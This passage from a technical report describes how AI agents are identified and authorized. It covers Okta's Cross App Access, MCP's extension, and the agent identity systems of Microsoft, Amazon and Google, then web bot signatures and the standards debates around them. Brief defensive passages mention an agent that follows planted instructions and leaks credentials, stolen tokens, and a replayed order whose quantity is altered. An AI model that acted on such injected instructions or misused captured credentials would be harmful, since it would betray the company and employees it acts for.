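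| resource, scope | The tracker and the permitted action | Whether to grant all, part or none of it |
| jti, iat, exp | A unique number, the time of issue and the expiry time | The ID-JAG is still valid |

Because of the "aud" check, a stolen ID-JAG is useless at any other company. To pass the "client_id" check, a thief would also need the agent's own key. Parecki and colleagues therefore advise limiting the method to programs that can keep a secret. The desktop version of the Summary Agent has no secret, so under the draft it should send the employee to an ordinary consent screen. The example here assumes the manufacturer runs the agent on its own server.

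Atlassian, which makes project-tracking software, found it difficult to match people to accounts because the identity provider may identify an employee by an opaque number, an email address or an identifier from an older login system. Atlassian therefore requires a verified identity in the ID-JAG so that it can find the right account. It can still refuse or reduce access when the ID-JAG is valid, and its products accept only tokens that Atlassian issues. This is the separation Parecki argued for in April 2025.

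The draft offers less support for long delegation chains. An ID-JAG can carry an "act" entry that names an agent separately from the employee, but the draft sets no rules for checking or issuing it. Parecki and colleagues warn that a client might pair a real employee's token with a less trusted agent's token and so exaggerate what that agent may do. The "client_id" field identifies the program that connects, which isn't enough to identify an agent if several run behind one program. Each ID-JAG works at only one authorization server, so a second hop to another company needs a new one.

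### When an employee leaves

With ordinary consent, each of the seven services may have issued a refresh token that still works after the employee's company login is closed. An administrator then has to find and cancel the connections one by one. Under the ID-JAG draft, services should not issue refresh tokens, so the agent has to return to the identity provider for a new ID-JAG. The provider refuses once the administrator has closed the employee's account.

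Access tokens keep working until they expire, and the draft sets no maximum lifetime. In its sample messages, the ID-JAG lasts five minutes and the access token lasts 24 hours. An agent that obtained an ID-JAG just before the employee's account closed could redeem it up to five minutes later and keep its access for another 24 hours. Anthropic's solution is to give tokens shorter lifetimes, since renewing one no longer interrupts anyone.

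Much shorter times seem practical. Le Fil IA's *Contrôler l'accès des agents IA avec Okta Cross App Access* (2026) summarises a test that combined Okta with AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents. After an administrator removed a user's access to the agent, Okta refused new requests within about a second, and existing tokens expired in under five minutes. The extra steps added roughly 0.6 seconds to a request of about 30 seconds. AI agents wrote the summary, so the figures are best taken as a rough guide.

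Services often keep their own copies of customers' user accounts, and these can be out of date. *Cross-App Access*, a guide from the login software vendor Descope, warns that Microsoft Entra ID sends account changes to other services about every 40 minutes and that closing an account often takes longer. An administrator who needs it done at once can trigger the update by hand.

The renewal step also helps with the summary that the agent posts every Monday at three in the morning. The draft allows an identity provider to accept its own refresh token in place of the ID token, so the agent can get a new ID-JAG while the employee is asleep. The provider may instead require a fresh login with stronger checks, in which case the job has to wait for the employee.

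### How Okta's proposal became an MCP extension

The Internet-Draft *Identity Assertion Authorization Grant* (Parecki and McGuinness, 2024) set out the idea in July 2024. Okta, Parecki's employer, announced it under the name Cross App Access on 23 June 2025. According to SiliconANGLE's *Okta debuts Cross App Access to secure AI agent interactions* (2025), the company aimed it at independent software makers who wanted to sell to large organisations.

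The IETF's OAuth working group issued a call for adoption of *Identity Assertion Authorization Grant* (Parecki, 2025) on 25 August. The group's first version (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2025) followed two weeks later, on 8 September. Its third author, Brian Campbell, works for Ping Identity, which competes with Okta. Adoption gave the working group control over later changes, but it did not make the document a standard.

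MCP adopted the method in November 2025, through a proposal known as SEP-990. As with metadata documents, it did so before the IETF had finished specifying the method. MCP's maintainers declared the extension stable on 18 June 2026, although the underlying IETF draft was still changing. Four weeks earlier, Parecki (2026) had announced a fourth revision, partly in response to companies that were building the method and used SAML, an older single sign-on standard. That revision was due to expire on 22 November 2026, because an Internet-Draft lapses after six months unless it is renewed.

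Model Context Protocol and Anthropic named these participants at the launch:

| Role | Participants |
|---|---|
| Identity provider | Okta |
| Clients | Anthropic's Claude, Claude Code and Cowork; Microsoft's Visual Studio Code |
| Services | Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase, with Slack to follow |
| Customers of Anthropic's beta | HubSpot, Ramp, Webflow and others |

Okta was the only identity provider. The specification was called "stable," but Anthropic offered the feature as a beta to business customers who applied for it, and Atlassian's support for it was in private beta.

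### What followed the launch

Five days later, on 23 June, Okta named 26 early adopters. Five were clients, including the code editor Cursor and the software company Docker. Twelve were services that agents could reach, and Zoom was in both groups. The other ten sold or maintained software that developers use to connect agents and services. In the announcement, Okta called the protocol "vendor-neutral" and wrote that customers of those ten could "plug directly into Okta's identity and policy engine".

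Okta's September 2025 product plans listed Cross App Access as part of a new paid product, Okta for AI Agents, priced monthly per "workload principal", roughly each agent or other program with its own identity. In August 2026 Okta instead included Cross App Access in its ordinary single sign-on plans at no extra cost, under the name Agent SSO. More than 20,000 customers use those plans. The paid product finds unregistered agents, controls agents that don't support Cross App Access, and adds regular access reviews and an emergency off switch. Including Cross App Access at no extra cost makes it more attractive to software makers, and Okta can still charge for managing the agents. By August 2026 Okta's catalogue of ready-made integrations also included the note-taking service Notion.

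Okta launched the Blueprint Alliance at its annual conference in September. *Okta advances agentic AI security through Blueprint Alliance* (Gayton, 2026) describes it as a group of technology vendors with a shared architecture and shared controls for agents. *Okta builds shared architecture for agent runtime security* (Anthony, 2026) names Amazon Web Services and the security company CrowdStrike as partners. According to *「1社ではAIエージェントを守れない」* (TECH+, 2026), the common framework covers where agents are, what they can do, what they are doing and how to stop them. The alliance is broader than Cross App Access, and a company can take part without issuing any ID-JAGs. The Liberty Alliance, an industry group from the early 2000s that also promoted shared login standards, is a precedent.

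In November 2026, Okta began to support other identity providers that use Cross App Access, which is the change that matters most for competition. FinWave Japan's *Okta、「Okta for AI Agents」で他社IdPの標準対応を本日から提供* (2026) names Ping, Descope and Oracle, and gives the example of a company that buys another. The acquired company's employees and agents can stay with their old provider. To use an application that Okta protects, one of those agents presents a token from that provider. Okta checks the token, issues its own short-lived one and records both the employee and the agent. Administrators can also use Okta to cut off an agent's new access.

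The acquired company can keep its login system, which saves a good deal of work. But the parent must still copy the users into Okta and register the agents in Okta for AI Agents, the paid product. The feature therefore admits users from other login providers, while Okta still controls access to the applications it already protects.

### What central control does well

Model Context Protocol's main arguments for the extension are that it helps companies set access policies and audit connections. An administrator can limit a service to the sales group, for example, using groups the company already maintains. The identity provider then has a single list of which employees connected which clients to which services. Anthropic also lets administrators require that a service connect only through the identity provider, which prevents employees from accidentally connecting a personal account.

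Central revocation may be the most valuable part. If a client turns out to be unsafe, the security team can withdraw its approval in one place instead of asking 2,000 people to disconnect it from seven services. Companies that let agents share ordinary credentials can't cut off a client this way.

The provider's central record shows only that an agent asked for access and received it, although Okta's June announcement promised a trail of the actions an agent takes. InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* points out that the extension does not inspect what passes between client and server afterwards. If the agent deletes forty records with a valid token, the deletions appear in the service's log, not the provider's. The extension also does not stop prompt injection.

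The extension also works only with services that have added support for it, and most haven't, according to Nango, which builds connections to more than 900 APIs. Services that accept only fixed keys, such as the email-sending service SendGrid, can't support the extension until they adopt OAuth. A company that turns it on will therefore still need consent screens and stored keys for some time.

### The identity provider as gatekeeper

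If every agent connection needs an ID-JAG, whoever runs the identity provider can block any of them. Okta openly wrote of "making the identity provider the control point" in its June 2026 announcement.

The security side of this objection is weaker than it first appears. An attacker who took over the identity provider could issue ID-JAGs in any employee's name, but with single sign-on the same attacker could already log in as that employee. To use a forged ID-JAG, the attacker would also need the credentials of a client that the service recognises. Outages are a more serious worry, because with five-minute tokens a failure at the identity provider would stop most agents within minutes. Tokens that last a day would let them keep working through it. A company that uses short-lived tokens to cut off leavers quickly therefore depends more on the provider.

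The provider also has some practical influence over which connections are easy to set up. A client may have a different ID at each service, and the provider must put the right one in the ID-JAG. The five clients and twelve services on Okta's June list could require about 60 records, and the draft leaves the provider to decide how to collect them. Ready-made integrations spare customers much of this work, which favours a provider with a large catalogue. Metadata documents would remove the need for these records.

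Supporters reply that nobody has to use Okta. Anthropic invites any identity provider to implement the extension, and the draft is public. A service can accept several providers, although it must set up each one. It can also refuse any ID-JAG. This is a good answer to the fear that one company will control every connection, if rival identity providers actually issue ID-JAGs.

Several vendors support ID-JAGs, or have announced that they do. Descope's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* explains how to issue them for a company's own agents and how to accept them from customers' agents. Ping Identity's *Identity for AI* illustrates the method with an assistant that gathers sales and support records from two systems. EmpowerID, a smaller vendor, says its product can both issue and accept ID-JAGs. Keycloak, a widely used open-source identity server, is further behind. It appears on Okta's list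 of adopters, but its guide still marked the instructions for issuing ID-JAGs as "TBD". Tests between rival products would be better evidence than these statements, and the industry has begun to hold such tests.

Microsoft and Google matter more than all of these because so many companies use their login systems. There is no firm evidence that either Microsoft Entra ID or Google issues ID-JAGs. Model Context Protocol listed Microsoft among the extension's adopters, but for Visual Studio Code, a client that uses ID-JAGs from someone else's identity provider. Okta's June list of adopters included neither Entra ID nor Google as an identity provider, and FinWave Japan doesn't name them among the providers that Okta began to support in November. The only hint that either issues ID-JAGs is in Descope's guide, which mentions Entra as an example of a customer's login system that might govern agents,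 but this isn't confirmation from Microsoft.

Since May 2026, Okta has offered Okta for AI Agents to companies that keep their employees' accounts in Entra ID or Ping. Such a company could leave those accounts where they are, but it would pay a second identity vendor to control its agents.

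## Agent identity inside the Microsoft, Amazon and Google clouds

Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell their own systems for controlling agents. Their advantage over Okta is that they operate the computers that agents run on, so they can check which program is running and give it a credential directly. Nobody has to paste a key into the agent's settings, where it might stay for years.

### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

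Entra already keeps a directory with a record for each of a company's employees. Agent ID adds a record for each agent, called an agent identity, and templates for these records, called agent identity blueprints. According to Microsoft, a blueprint can only create and remove agent identities in the directory. The manufacturer could make one blueprint for the Summary Agent and create an agent identity from it for each of forty sales teams. Some systems accept only user accounts, so an administrator can also give an agent one, with a mailbox and calendar if needed.

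The forty agents have no credentials of their own. The blueprint authenticates to Entra and names one of its agents, and Entra then issues tokens to that agent. Microsoft prefers the blueprint to use a managed identity, a credential that its Azure cloud creates and replaces automatically. Client secrets also work, but Microsoft advises against them in production. That advice is sound because a thief with the blueprint's credential could presumably get tokens as any of the forty agents.

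In Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow, an agent acting for an employee exchanges the employee's token for a new one. Entra issues these tokens only for services registered with it. This system doesn't handle API keys for other services, so the developer has to store them elsewhere.

Administrators set policy through Conditional Access, a system of if-then rules that Entra applies when a person or program requests a token. One rule might require employees to pass a second login check before an agent can read their email. Another might block every agent that administrators have labeled as handling confidential data, and a third might cover all forty sales agents by naming their blueprint. An agent working under its own identity can't pass a second login check, so the only available control is to block it.

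Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* explains that each rule applies to the subject of the token. When the Summary Agent works for an employee, the subject is the employee, so a rule that blocks the agent's identity has no effect on those requests. To block them, the administrator has to write the rule for the employee or disable the agent altogether. Microsoft also warns that Conditional Access allows every agent's token request until an administrator adds a rule to block unapproved agents.

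### The Agent 365 registry and its licences

Organisations registered more than 50 million agents in Microsoft's Agent 365 registry between its launch in May 2026 and mid-November, according to Microsoft (2026). The registry automatically includes Microsoft's own agents, so customers didn't choose to register all of them. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, also gives every new agent an Entra identity, and KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* (2026) reports that customers can't opt out.

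Any Microsoft cloud subscription includes agent identities, the registry, basic usage figures and the ability to block or delete an agent. Companies must pay extra for an Agent 365 licence to set detailed rules for agents through Conditional Access. The licence also covers threat detection, access to the registry through Microsoft's Graph API, and "registry sync", which brings in agents from other companies' platforms.

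Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about which agent identity features cost extra. The licensing terms include agent identity at no extra cost, but the product overview requires an Agent 365 or Microsoft 365 E7 licence for anyone using Agent ID features. EntraDiff's *Licensing Agent Id* (2026), an AI-written summary of changes to Microsoft's documentation, dates the stricter wording to August 2026. Both pages list Conditional Access for agents as an extra cost.

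A company whose 2,000 employees all use agents with the paid features would pay $15 a month per employee, or $360,000 a year, however many agents it ran. Most large customers also need Microsoft 365 E5, or two of Microsoft's security suites, for each of those employees. In Microsoft's example of a company with 8,500 workers, the 5,000 with the cheaper E3 licence can't have Agent 365 at all. Microsoft concedes that customers may struggle to tell which employees use an agent and therefore need a licence.

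### The sales summary, step by step

Suppose the manufacturer uses Entra and has registered its sales system there. An Entra agent identity can't open a consent screen, so an administrator has to approve access to sales records on the blueprint first and let its agents inherit that permission. The process then follows Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows*:

1. The employee logs in to the chat window, which receives a token whose audience is the blueprint.
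2. The chat window passes this token to the service that runs the agent.
3. The service authenticates as the blueprint, using its managed identity, and names the Summary Agent. Entra returns an exchange token.
4. The service makes a second request, this time as the Summary Agent. It sends both tokens and names the sales system.
5. Entra checks that the employee's token was for this blueprint and that the exchange token belongs to this agent. It applies the Conditional Access rules for the employee and issues a token for the sales system.
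6. The agent presents that token, and the sales system returns the customer's record if the employee may see it.

The second request looks like this in shortened form:

```http
POST /oauth2/v2.0/token

client_id=summary-agent
&scope=https://sales.manufacturer.example/read-records
&client_assertion=EXCHANGE_TOKEN
&assertion=EMPLOYEE_TOKEN
&requested_token_use=on_behalf_of
&grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:jwt-bearer
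```

This does the same job as the token exchange in RFC 8693 but uses different fields. It has no "subject token" or "actor token", and it puts the sales system's address in "scope", whereas MCP expects a separate "resource" parameter. An AWS (Amazon Web Services) guide to connecting agents to SAP's business software describes on-behalf-of access as RFC 8693 and lists Entra among the providers that support it. But Microsoft's sample request uses an older OAuth method with a parameter of Microsoft's own. A developer who wrote an agent for the published standard would have to change this part of the code for Entra.

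The agent now has the record but can't yet post the summary, because its token works only with the sales system. If the distributor has registered its tracker with Entra and made it available to other companies, the manufacturer's administrator can add the tracker to the directory and approve the agent's access. The agent then repeats steps 4 and 5 with the tracker as the target.

Otherwise the agent needs a token or key from the distributor's own system, perhaps through an ordinary OAuth login. Conditional Access doesn't apply to that connection, and Entra logs a token for the sales system but nothing for the tracker. An ID-JAG would suit this case well if Entra issued one.

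For the Monday run at three in the morning, Entra can give the agent a refresh token in advance. The agent uses it to get new tokens for the employee without another login. The agent could also work under its own identity, but then its requests to the sales system would no longer identify the employee it was working for.

### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity

AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents, represents each agent with a workload identity, a record that contains a name, an Amazon Resource Name (the identifier AWS gives each resource a customer creates) and the addresses an OAuth login may return to. AWS compares the directory of these records to the user pools in Cognito, its login product. AWS's *Understanding workload identities* calls the identity a stable anchor because it stays the same whether the agent uses an AWS role, an OAuth token or an API key.

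The agent requests a workload access token from AgentCore, giving its own name and, if it is acting for a user, that user's identifier. It then uses the token to get credentials for other services.

AWS distinguishes inbound authorization, which covers who may call the agent, from outbound authorization, which covers what the agent may reach and which credentials it uses there. AWS's *Introducing Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity* lists two main options for inbound authorization. A caller can sign the request with credentials from AWS Identity and Access Management (IAM), Amazon's permission system, or present a token from an OAuth or OpenID Connect provider.

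The inbound method affects how AgentCore identifies the user an agent is working for. A token from the user's identity provider identifies the user, but an IAM signature identifies only the calling program. With a signature, the caller must send the user's identifier in a separate header, according to heeki's *Managing credentials and secrets in agentic applications with AgentCore Identity*. AgentCore uses that identifier to look up the user's tokens for other services. AWS allows only trusted callers to set the header, because otherwise any program could name a sales director and have the agent work with the director's access.

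AgentCore keeps third-party credentials in a token vault. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · AI Practitioner*, a set of study notes for an AWS certification, explains that the vault encrypts OAuth tokens, client secrets and API keys, and releases a credential only when the agent proves its workload identity. The agent never receives the long-term secret or the refresh token. In the example, the employee would approve access to the distributor's tracker once, and AgentCore could fetch a new access token for each Monday's run.

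When an employee first approves an agent's access to the tracker, nothing guarantees that the browser returning from the tracker's login page belongs to that employee's session. In AWS's *Secure AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity on Amazon ECS*, a customer who hosts an agent on Amazon's container service also has to run a small "session binding" service that links each approval to the user who started it. Without this service, one employee's agent might get another's access to the tracker.

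For Amazon's own services, an administrator can attach permissions to the IAM role the agent runs under. Two agents that share a role also share its permissions, much like the shared service accounts in the surveys. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reported on 2 December that AWS had previewed separate IAM identities for individual agents, along with rule checks on their actions.

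### Google's Agent Identity and SPIFFE

Google names its agents using SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone), an open set of standards for identifying running programs. A SPIFFE ID looks like a web address. The Summary Agent's might be:

```
spiffe://agents.global.org-482100653907.system.id.goog
  /resources/aiplatform/projects/7301946528
  /locations/europe-west1/reasoningEngines/summary-agent
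```

The first line names the trust domain, the authority that vouches for the agent, which here is the manufacturer's part of Google's system. The rest gives the agent's location in Google Cloud. AgentWeave's *Identity & SPIFFE* notes that this path is only a name and gives the agent no access.

A program proves its SPIFFE ID with a credential. A company can run its own software to issue these credentials, usually SPIRE. TrueFoundry's *Agent Governance with SPIFFE and SPIRE* explains that SPIRE checks where a program is running and issues it a short-lived identity document, so the program doesn't need a permanent secret. Several IETF drafts on workload identity build on the same idea.

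Google Cloud gives each agent an X.509 certificate, the kind that secure websites use. The certificate is valid for 24 hours and renews automatically. When the agent calls a Google service, both sides present certificates (mutual TLS). Google also binds the agent's access tokens to its certificate. This improves on ordinary bearer tokens because someone who copied a token from a log could not use it without the agent's private key.

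When an agent acts for a user, Google Cloud tracks three identities: the user, the agent, and the combination of the two with whatever access the user approved. The user approves access on a consent screen, and both the user and the agent then appear in the logs.

Google's equivalent of Amazon's vault is the auth manager, which stores API keys, client secrets and users' OAuth tokens. If a company also uses Google's Agent Gateway and Gemini Enterprise, the auth manager encrypts users' credentials and the gateway decrypts them as requests go out, so the agent never sees them. This prevents an agent that follows planted instructions from leaking those credentials, although it could still misuse the connection.

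Administrators write IAM rules that name the agent directly. They can also set a limit on what the agent may reach, which applies even if someone later grants it more access. But Google ties the name to a particular copy of the agent, so if the manufacturer deletes the Summary Agent and installs the same code again, the new copy gets a new SPIFFE ID and an administrator has to grant its permissions again. The old rules stay in place, inactive, until someone removes them by hand.

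### Open and proprietary parts

All three systems use some published standards and document their own interfaces in detail. Neither practice guarantees that a customer can move its agent identities elsewhere.

| System | Open format | Documented but proprietary interface | Cannot be exported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | OAuth 2.0, signed tokens | Blueprints, Conditional Access rules, the Graph API, extra fields in requests and tokens | Agent identities, and the permissions attached to them in Entra |
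| Amazon AgentCore Identity | OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect, signed tokens | Workload identity and vault requests, IAM signatures and roles, the user-ID header | Workload identities, and refresh tokens that the vault withholds from agents |
| Google Agent Identity | SPIFFE IDs, X.509 certificates, mutual TLS, OAuth 2.0 | The auth manager, IAM rules that name agents, access limits | Names in Google's trust domain, and users' credentials that the gateway withholds from agents |

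The last column needs some qualification. An administrator can copy out an agent's name or write down its permissions, but another cloud can't issue credentials under that name or enforce rules written for Entra. The manufacturer may have kept copies of the API keys it put in a vault. It is less likely to have the refresh tokens that 2,000 employees created by clicking "allow", so each employee would probably have to click it again.

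Google uses the most open identity format, since any software that supports SPIFFE can read the ID. But the ID's domain ends in system.id.goog, and only Google can issue certificates for it. A company that ran SPIRE under its own domain could keep its agents' IDs when it changed clouds.

Microsoft's tokens follow the usual signed format but carry extra fields. The "xms_sub_fct" field describes the person or program the agent is working for, and "xms_idrel" describes how that person or program relates to the company that owns the service. Anybody can read these fields, but a service needs code written for Microsoft's tokens to use them.

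### The argument for using the cloud's own system

Much of the argument for these products is that they replace stored secrets, and that part of the argument is strong. Many surveyed companies use or plan to use static API keys for agents, and those keys keep working until someone cancels them. Managed identities and daily certificates remove that chore and leave developers no static key to publish by accident. The benefit is smaller for outside services that accept only API keys, because the company still has to store those keys, though a vault is safer than a text file.

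The platforms also promise one place to set access policy. In November 2026 Microsoft (2026) previewed a way to write an access requirement once and apply it to both people and agents. A company that has spent years writing such rules for its employees would rather extend them than start again with another vendor. AWS similarly appeals to companies with an existing login system by stressing that AgentCore works with other identity providers, so customers don't have to move their users. But a central policy covers only the requests that pass through the system enforcing it. Microsoft acknowledges that an agent with an API key bypasses Conditional Access.

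Quick revocation is the third attraction. Microsoft promises that disabling a blueprint "instantly shuts down all associated agents", which would spare a security team from disabling misbehaving agents one by one. "Instantly" is probably too strong, though. Disabling a blueprint prevents its agents from authenticating, but an access token that Entra has already issued may keep working until it expires, unless the service receiving it acts on an urgent warning from Entra. EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* also notes that disabling a blueprint globally can break agents in every other organisation that uses it.

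### Agents that run somewhere else

Suppose the manufacturer runs the Summary Agent on Amazon's AgentCore, but its sales system accepts only Entra tokens. Microsoft offers two ways to connect them. The manufacturer can run a small Microsoft program, called a sidecar, next to the agent to get tokens from Entra for it. Or the agent can exchange a token issued by AWS for an Entra token, once an administrator has configured Entra to trust the AWS token. Google's workload tokens can be exchanged in the same way.

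Either way, the agent ends up with two identities. In Microsoft's worked example, an agent that uses Amazon's models gets Entra tokens from the sidecar to call a weather service, but authenticates to Amazon separately with AWS credentials. The same guide also covers the opposite direction, in which a program running on Azure can present its Azure token to AWS and take on an AWS role, with no stored secret on either side.

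Amazon's AgentCore lets agents from outside AWS register, but Descope, which sells a competing product, points out that they still need AWS credentials because every identity operation goes through Amazon's interfaces. Descope adds that Cognito, AgentCore's default authorization server, lacks Dynamic Client Registration, so older MCP clients that depend on it can't register themselves there.

Signing in across clouds is easier for people than for agents. AWS's setup guide *Microsoft* explains how employees can log in to an AgentCore agent with their Entra accounts, and how the agent can get tokens for services that Entra protects. AgentCore checks Entra's signature on the employee's token directly. It could probably do the same with a token Entra issued to an agent, since the format is the same, but this would only let the agent call something on AgentCore, not give it access to the company's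 files on AWS.

Google is the most restrictive about which agents get an identity. It supports only those running on its own Agent Runtime, Gemini Enterprise and Cloud Run services. A program elsewhere can still reach Google Cloud as an ordinary outside workload. Google Cloud's *Configure Workload Identity Federation with X.509 certificates* describes how a company registers its own certificate authority with Google so that its programs can trade their certificates for short-lived Google credentials. The company can use the open SPIFFE format to restrict this access to a particular ID.

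SPIFFE is less useful when a Google-hosted agent needs access to another cloud. Google Cloud's *Agent identity and certificate management*, a conference session, promotes its agents' certificates for use across several clouds, but the other cloud has to decide to trust them. In the exchange that Microsoft documents, a Google-hosted agent presents a signed OpenID Connect token, not its SPIFFE certificate. Microsoft's *Google Cloud Federation*, a set of engineering notes from April 2026, also treats SPIFFE and the exchange for an Entra token as separate layers.

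Each cloud generally replaces the other clouds' credentials with its own before granting access to its resources. This is reasonable security practice because each operator can apply its own rules and expiry times. But an agent that works across all three clouds then has three identifiers, which an investigator has to match across three sets of logs.

Microsoft is trying to make its agent ID the common one across platforms. Agents that a customer connects from Amazon AgentCore, Google Vertex AI, Salesforce, Anthropic, OpenAI and several other platforms now receive an Entra Agent ID automatically, and Microsoft expects to finish the rollout in December 2026. Customers can then see all these agents in one list, which many companies will find worth paying for. The actions an administrator can take from that list vary by platform. Blocking the Summary Agent in Entra would stop it getting new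 tokens for the sales system, but if the agent also has an AWS role, someone may still have to remove that role in AWS.

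## How agents identify themselves to public websites and shops

Suppose the employee now asks the Summary Agent to compare the price of shipping boxes at ten online shops and order 500 from the cheapest. The shops have never dealt with the manufacturer and have no reason to trust its identity provider. Anyone can read their product pages without logging in, so the shops can't check the agent at login. Each shop has to distinguish the agent from bots it would rather keep out, such as those that copy whole catalogues or test stolen card numbers.

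Cloudflare runs one of the largest content delivery networks, whose computers stand between websites and their visitors, store copies of pages and filter out attacks. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half the traffic reaching sites on this network is automated.

Sites usually recognise a well-known bot by the name it sends or by its internet address. Any program can copy the name. The address is harder to fake, but an agent running in a rented cloud may share its address with other customers. The agent could agree on a secret with each shop, but that would bring back the registration problem across the whole web.

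### Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth adds a digital signature to each request. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), an IETF standard for signing chosen parts of a web request. The current draft is the work of Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google. In the version that Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out, the process would go like this for the Summary Agent:

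1. The manufacturer creates a pair of keys. The agent keeps the private key, and the manufacturer publishes the public key in a small file, the key directory, at a fixed path on its domain.
2. The agent signs parts of its request with the private key. These must include the shop's domain and the address that leads to the key directory.
3. The shop, or the delivery network in front of it, downloads the directory unless it already has a recent copy.
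4. It finds the key that the request names, then checks the signature and the expiry time.
5. The shop applies its own policy for that agent. It might let the agent in, slow it down or block it.

A signed request might look like this, with the long values shortened:

```http
GET /shipping-boxes HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://summary-agent.manufacturer.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
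    "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796470800;expires=1796470860;
    keyid="NFcWBst6...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:kX93b0...:
```

The "Signature-Agent" header gives the location of the key directory. "Signature-Input" lists the signed parts, makes the signature valid for one minute and identifies the key. An attacker who copied these headers couldn't use them at another shop, because the signature covers the domain ("@authority").

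As with Client ID Metadata Documents, the agent's identity depends on control of a web address. The draft lets an agent point to one of these documents if it lists the agent's keys, so the manufacturer could use one file for both MCP logins and public websites.

### What a valid signature does not prove

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. The owner of a bot that copies shop catalogues can buy a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly. If shops block that address, the owner can move to another one.

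Blocking bad signers is therefore of limited use. Recognising good ones is more promising, because an honest agent benefits from keeping the same address for years. But a shop that has never seen the Summary Agent needs another reason to trust it, which is why lists of approved agents matter so much.

The signature may also cover less than a shop expects, at minimum only the shop's domain and the "Signature-Agent" address. Anyone who obtained such a request could reuse its signature for any page at the same shop until the signature expired. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. The example above is safer because its signature also covers the method and path. But the contents of an order form stay unsigned unless the agent adds a digest of them. Without a digest, someone who copied an order request could change 500 boxes to 5,000, and the signature would still pass.

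If someone steals the private key, the manufacturer can only remove the matching public key from its directory and wait for stored copies to expire. In the draft's sample directory, that takes up to a day.

The signature also doesn't identify the person using the agent. Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* shows a request from OpenAI's browsing agent that names chatgpt.com as the signer. If one customer used that agent to hoard concert tickets, a ticket site that relied on the signature alone would have to block everyone who uses the agent. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the same problem, that servers see an intermediary but not its users. One remedy is a Hashed User ID, a scrambled account identifier. Sites can use it to act against one account behind a shared agent, according to Rijo's *Websites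 pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026).

An identifier that helps a ticket site could also help companies track people. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits their medical condition and gets them to a job interview they are hiding from their employer. Flanagan worries that identifiers could let different services connect such requests. This would be easy if an agent used the same identifier everywhere, and much harder if the identifier differed from site to site.

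### From Cloudflare's proposal to an IETF draft

Cloudflare published its proposal on 15 May 2025, the same day Meunier (2025) told the IETF's HTTP group about two early drafts. The agenda for a July meeting listed presentations from Cloudflare, OpenAI, the BBC, the web-hosting company Vercel and two Google teams, among others (IETF, 2025). On 23 October the IETF formed a working group, which had until April 2026 to submit its main specifications for approval (IESG, *WG Action*, 2025).

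Twelve days later, the group met in Montréal and could not agree on what problem it was solving. Several participants, including Brian Campbell, a co-author of the ID-JAG draft, wanted to settle the use cases first, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). The chairs skipped the detailed proposals and later conceded that many attendees disagreed with the group's charter.

Some objections concerned who would lose out. Daniel Gillmor imagined a bot from Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, that wants to see the prices an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot had to identify itself, a shop could show it different prices. The Summary Agent has the same problem, because a shop that recognised a large manufacturer might quote it a higher price. Gillmor also feared that the effect would be "a fast lane for well-resourced providers". Alissa Cooper doubted that a bot's identity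 was a good guide to its behaviour.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), an alternative that emerged from this dispute, proposes a way for sites to admit wanted bots and limit how often they send requests, without linking each request to a particular sender. On its July 2026 agenda, the working group gave this draft and the signature draft forty minutes each (IETF, 2026). Anonymous access would suit price comparison well, although someone would still have to decide which bots qualify.

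The working group adopted the signature draft on 1 September 2026, when the draft was about four months behind schedule. The draft still needs approval from the group and the IETF's leadership before it can become a standard. It will expire on 5 March 2027 unless its authors renew it.

### Adoption

Companies began using the signatures long before the working group adopted the draft. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* lists four products in its first group of "signed agents": OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Block's open-source Goose, and two services that run browsers for agents, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. By October 2025, Vercel, Shopify and Visa had also implemented the protocol, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication*.

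The guide *web-bot-auth* reports that Google is experimenting with signing its bots' requests, and that Amazon and Vercel, like Cloudflare, check signatures. Amazon also operates agents. In a post about its work with Amazon, Cloudflare explains that Amazon's AgentCore team wanted each customer to sign its own requests. A delivery network could then block one customer's badly behaved agent without blocking everything that runs on AgentCore. Akamai, another large delivery network, announced in December 2025 that it would support Visa's version of the protocol.

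Meunier and Major changed the format of the "Signature-Agent" line, but some early adopters still send the old one, so the draft allows sites to accept both. Most web requests carry no signature. A shop that turned away unsigned visitors would lose nearly all its human customers, so for now shops can use signatures only to give agents better treatment.

### Payment networks

Before selling the 500 boxes, the shop also wants assurance that the buyer approved the order and won't dispute the charge. In 2025, Visa, Mastercard and Google announced ways to provide it.

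Visa developed its Trusted Agent Protocol with Cloudflare and announced it in October of that year. The agent signs its requests much as in Web Bot Auth, but adds a tag that shows whether it is browsing or paying. It can also attach details that help the shop recognise a returning customer. The shop checks the signature against keys that Visa publishes for agents it has approved. Although Visa uses the open signature format, a site whose software accepts only the tag "web-bot-auth" would need extra code to handle Visa's tags.

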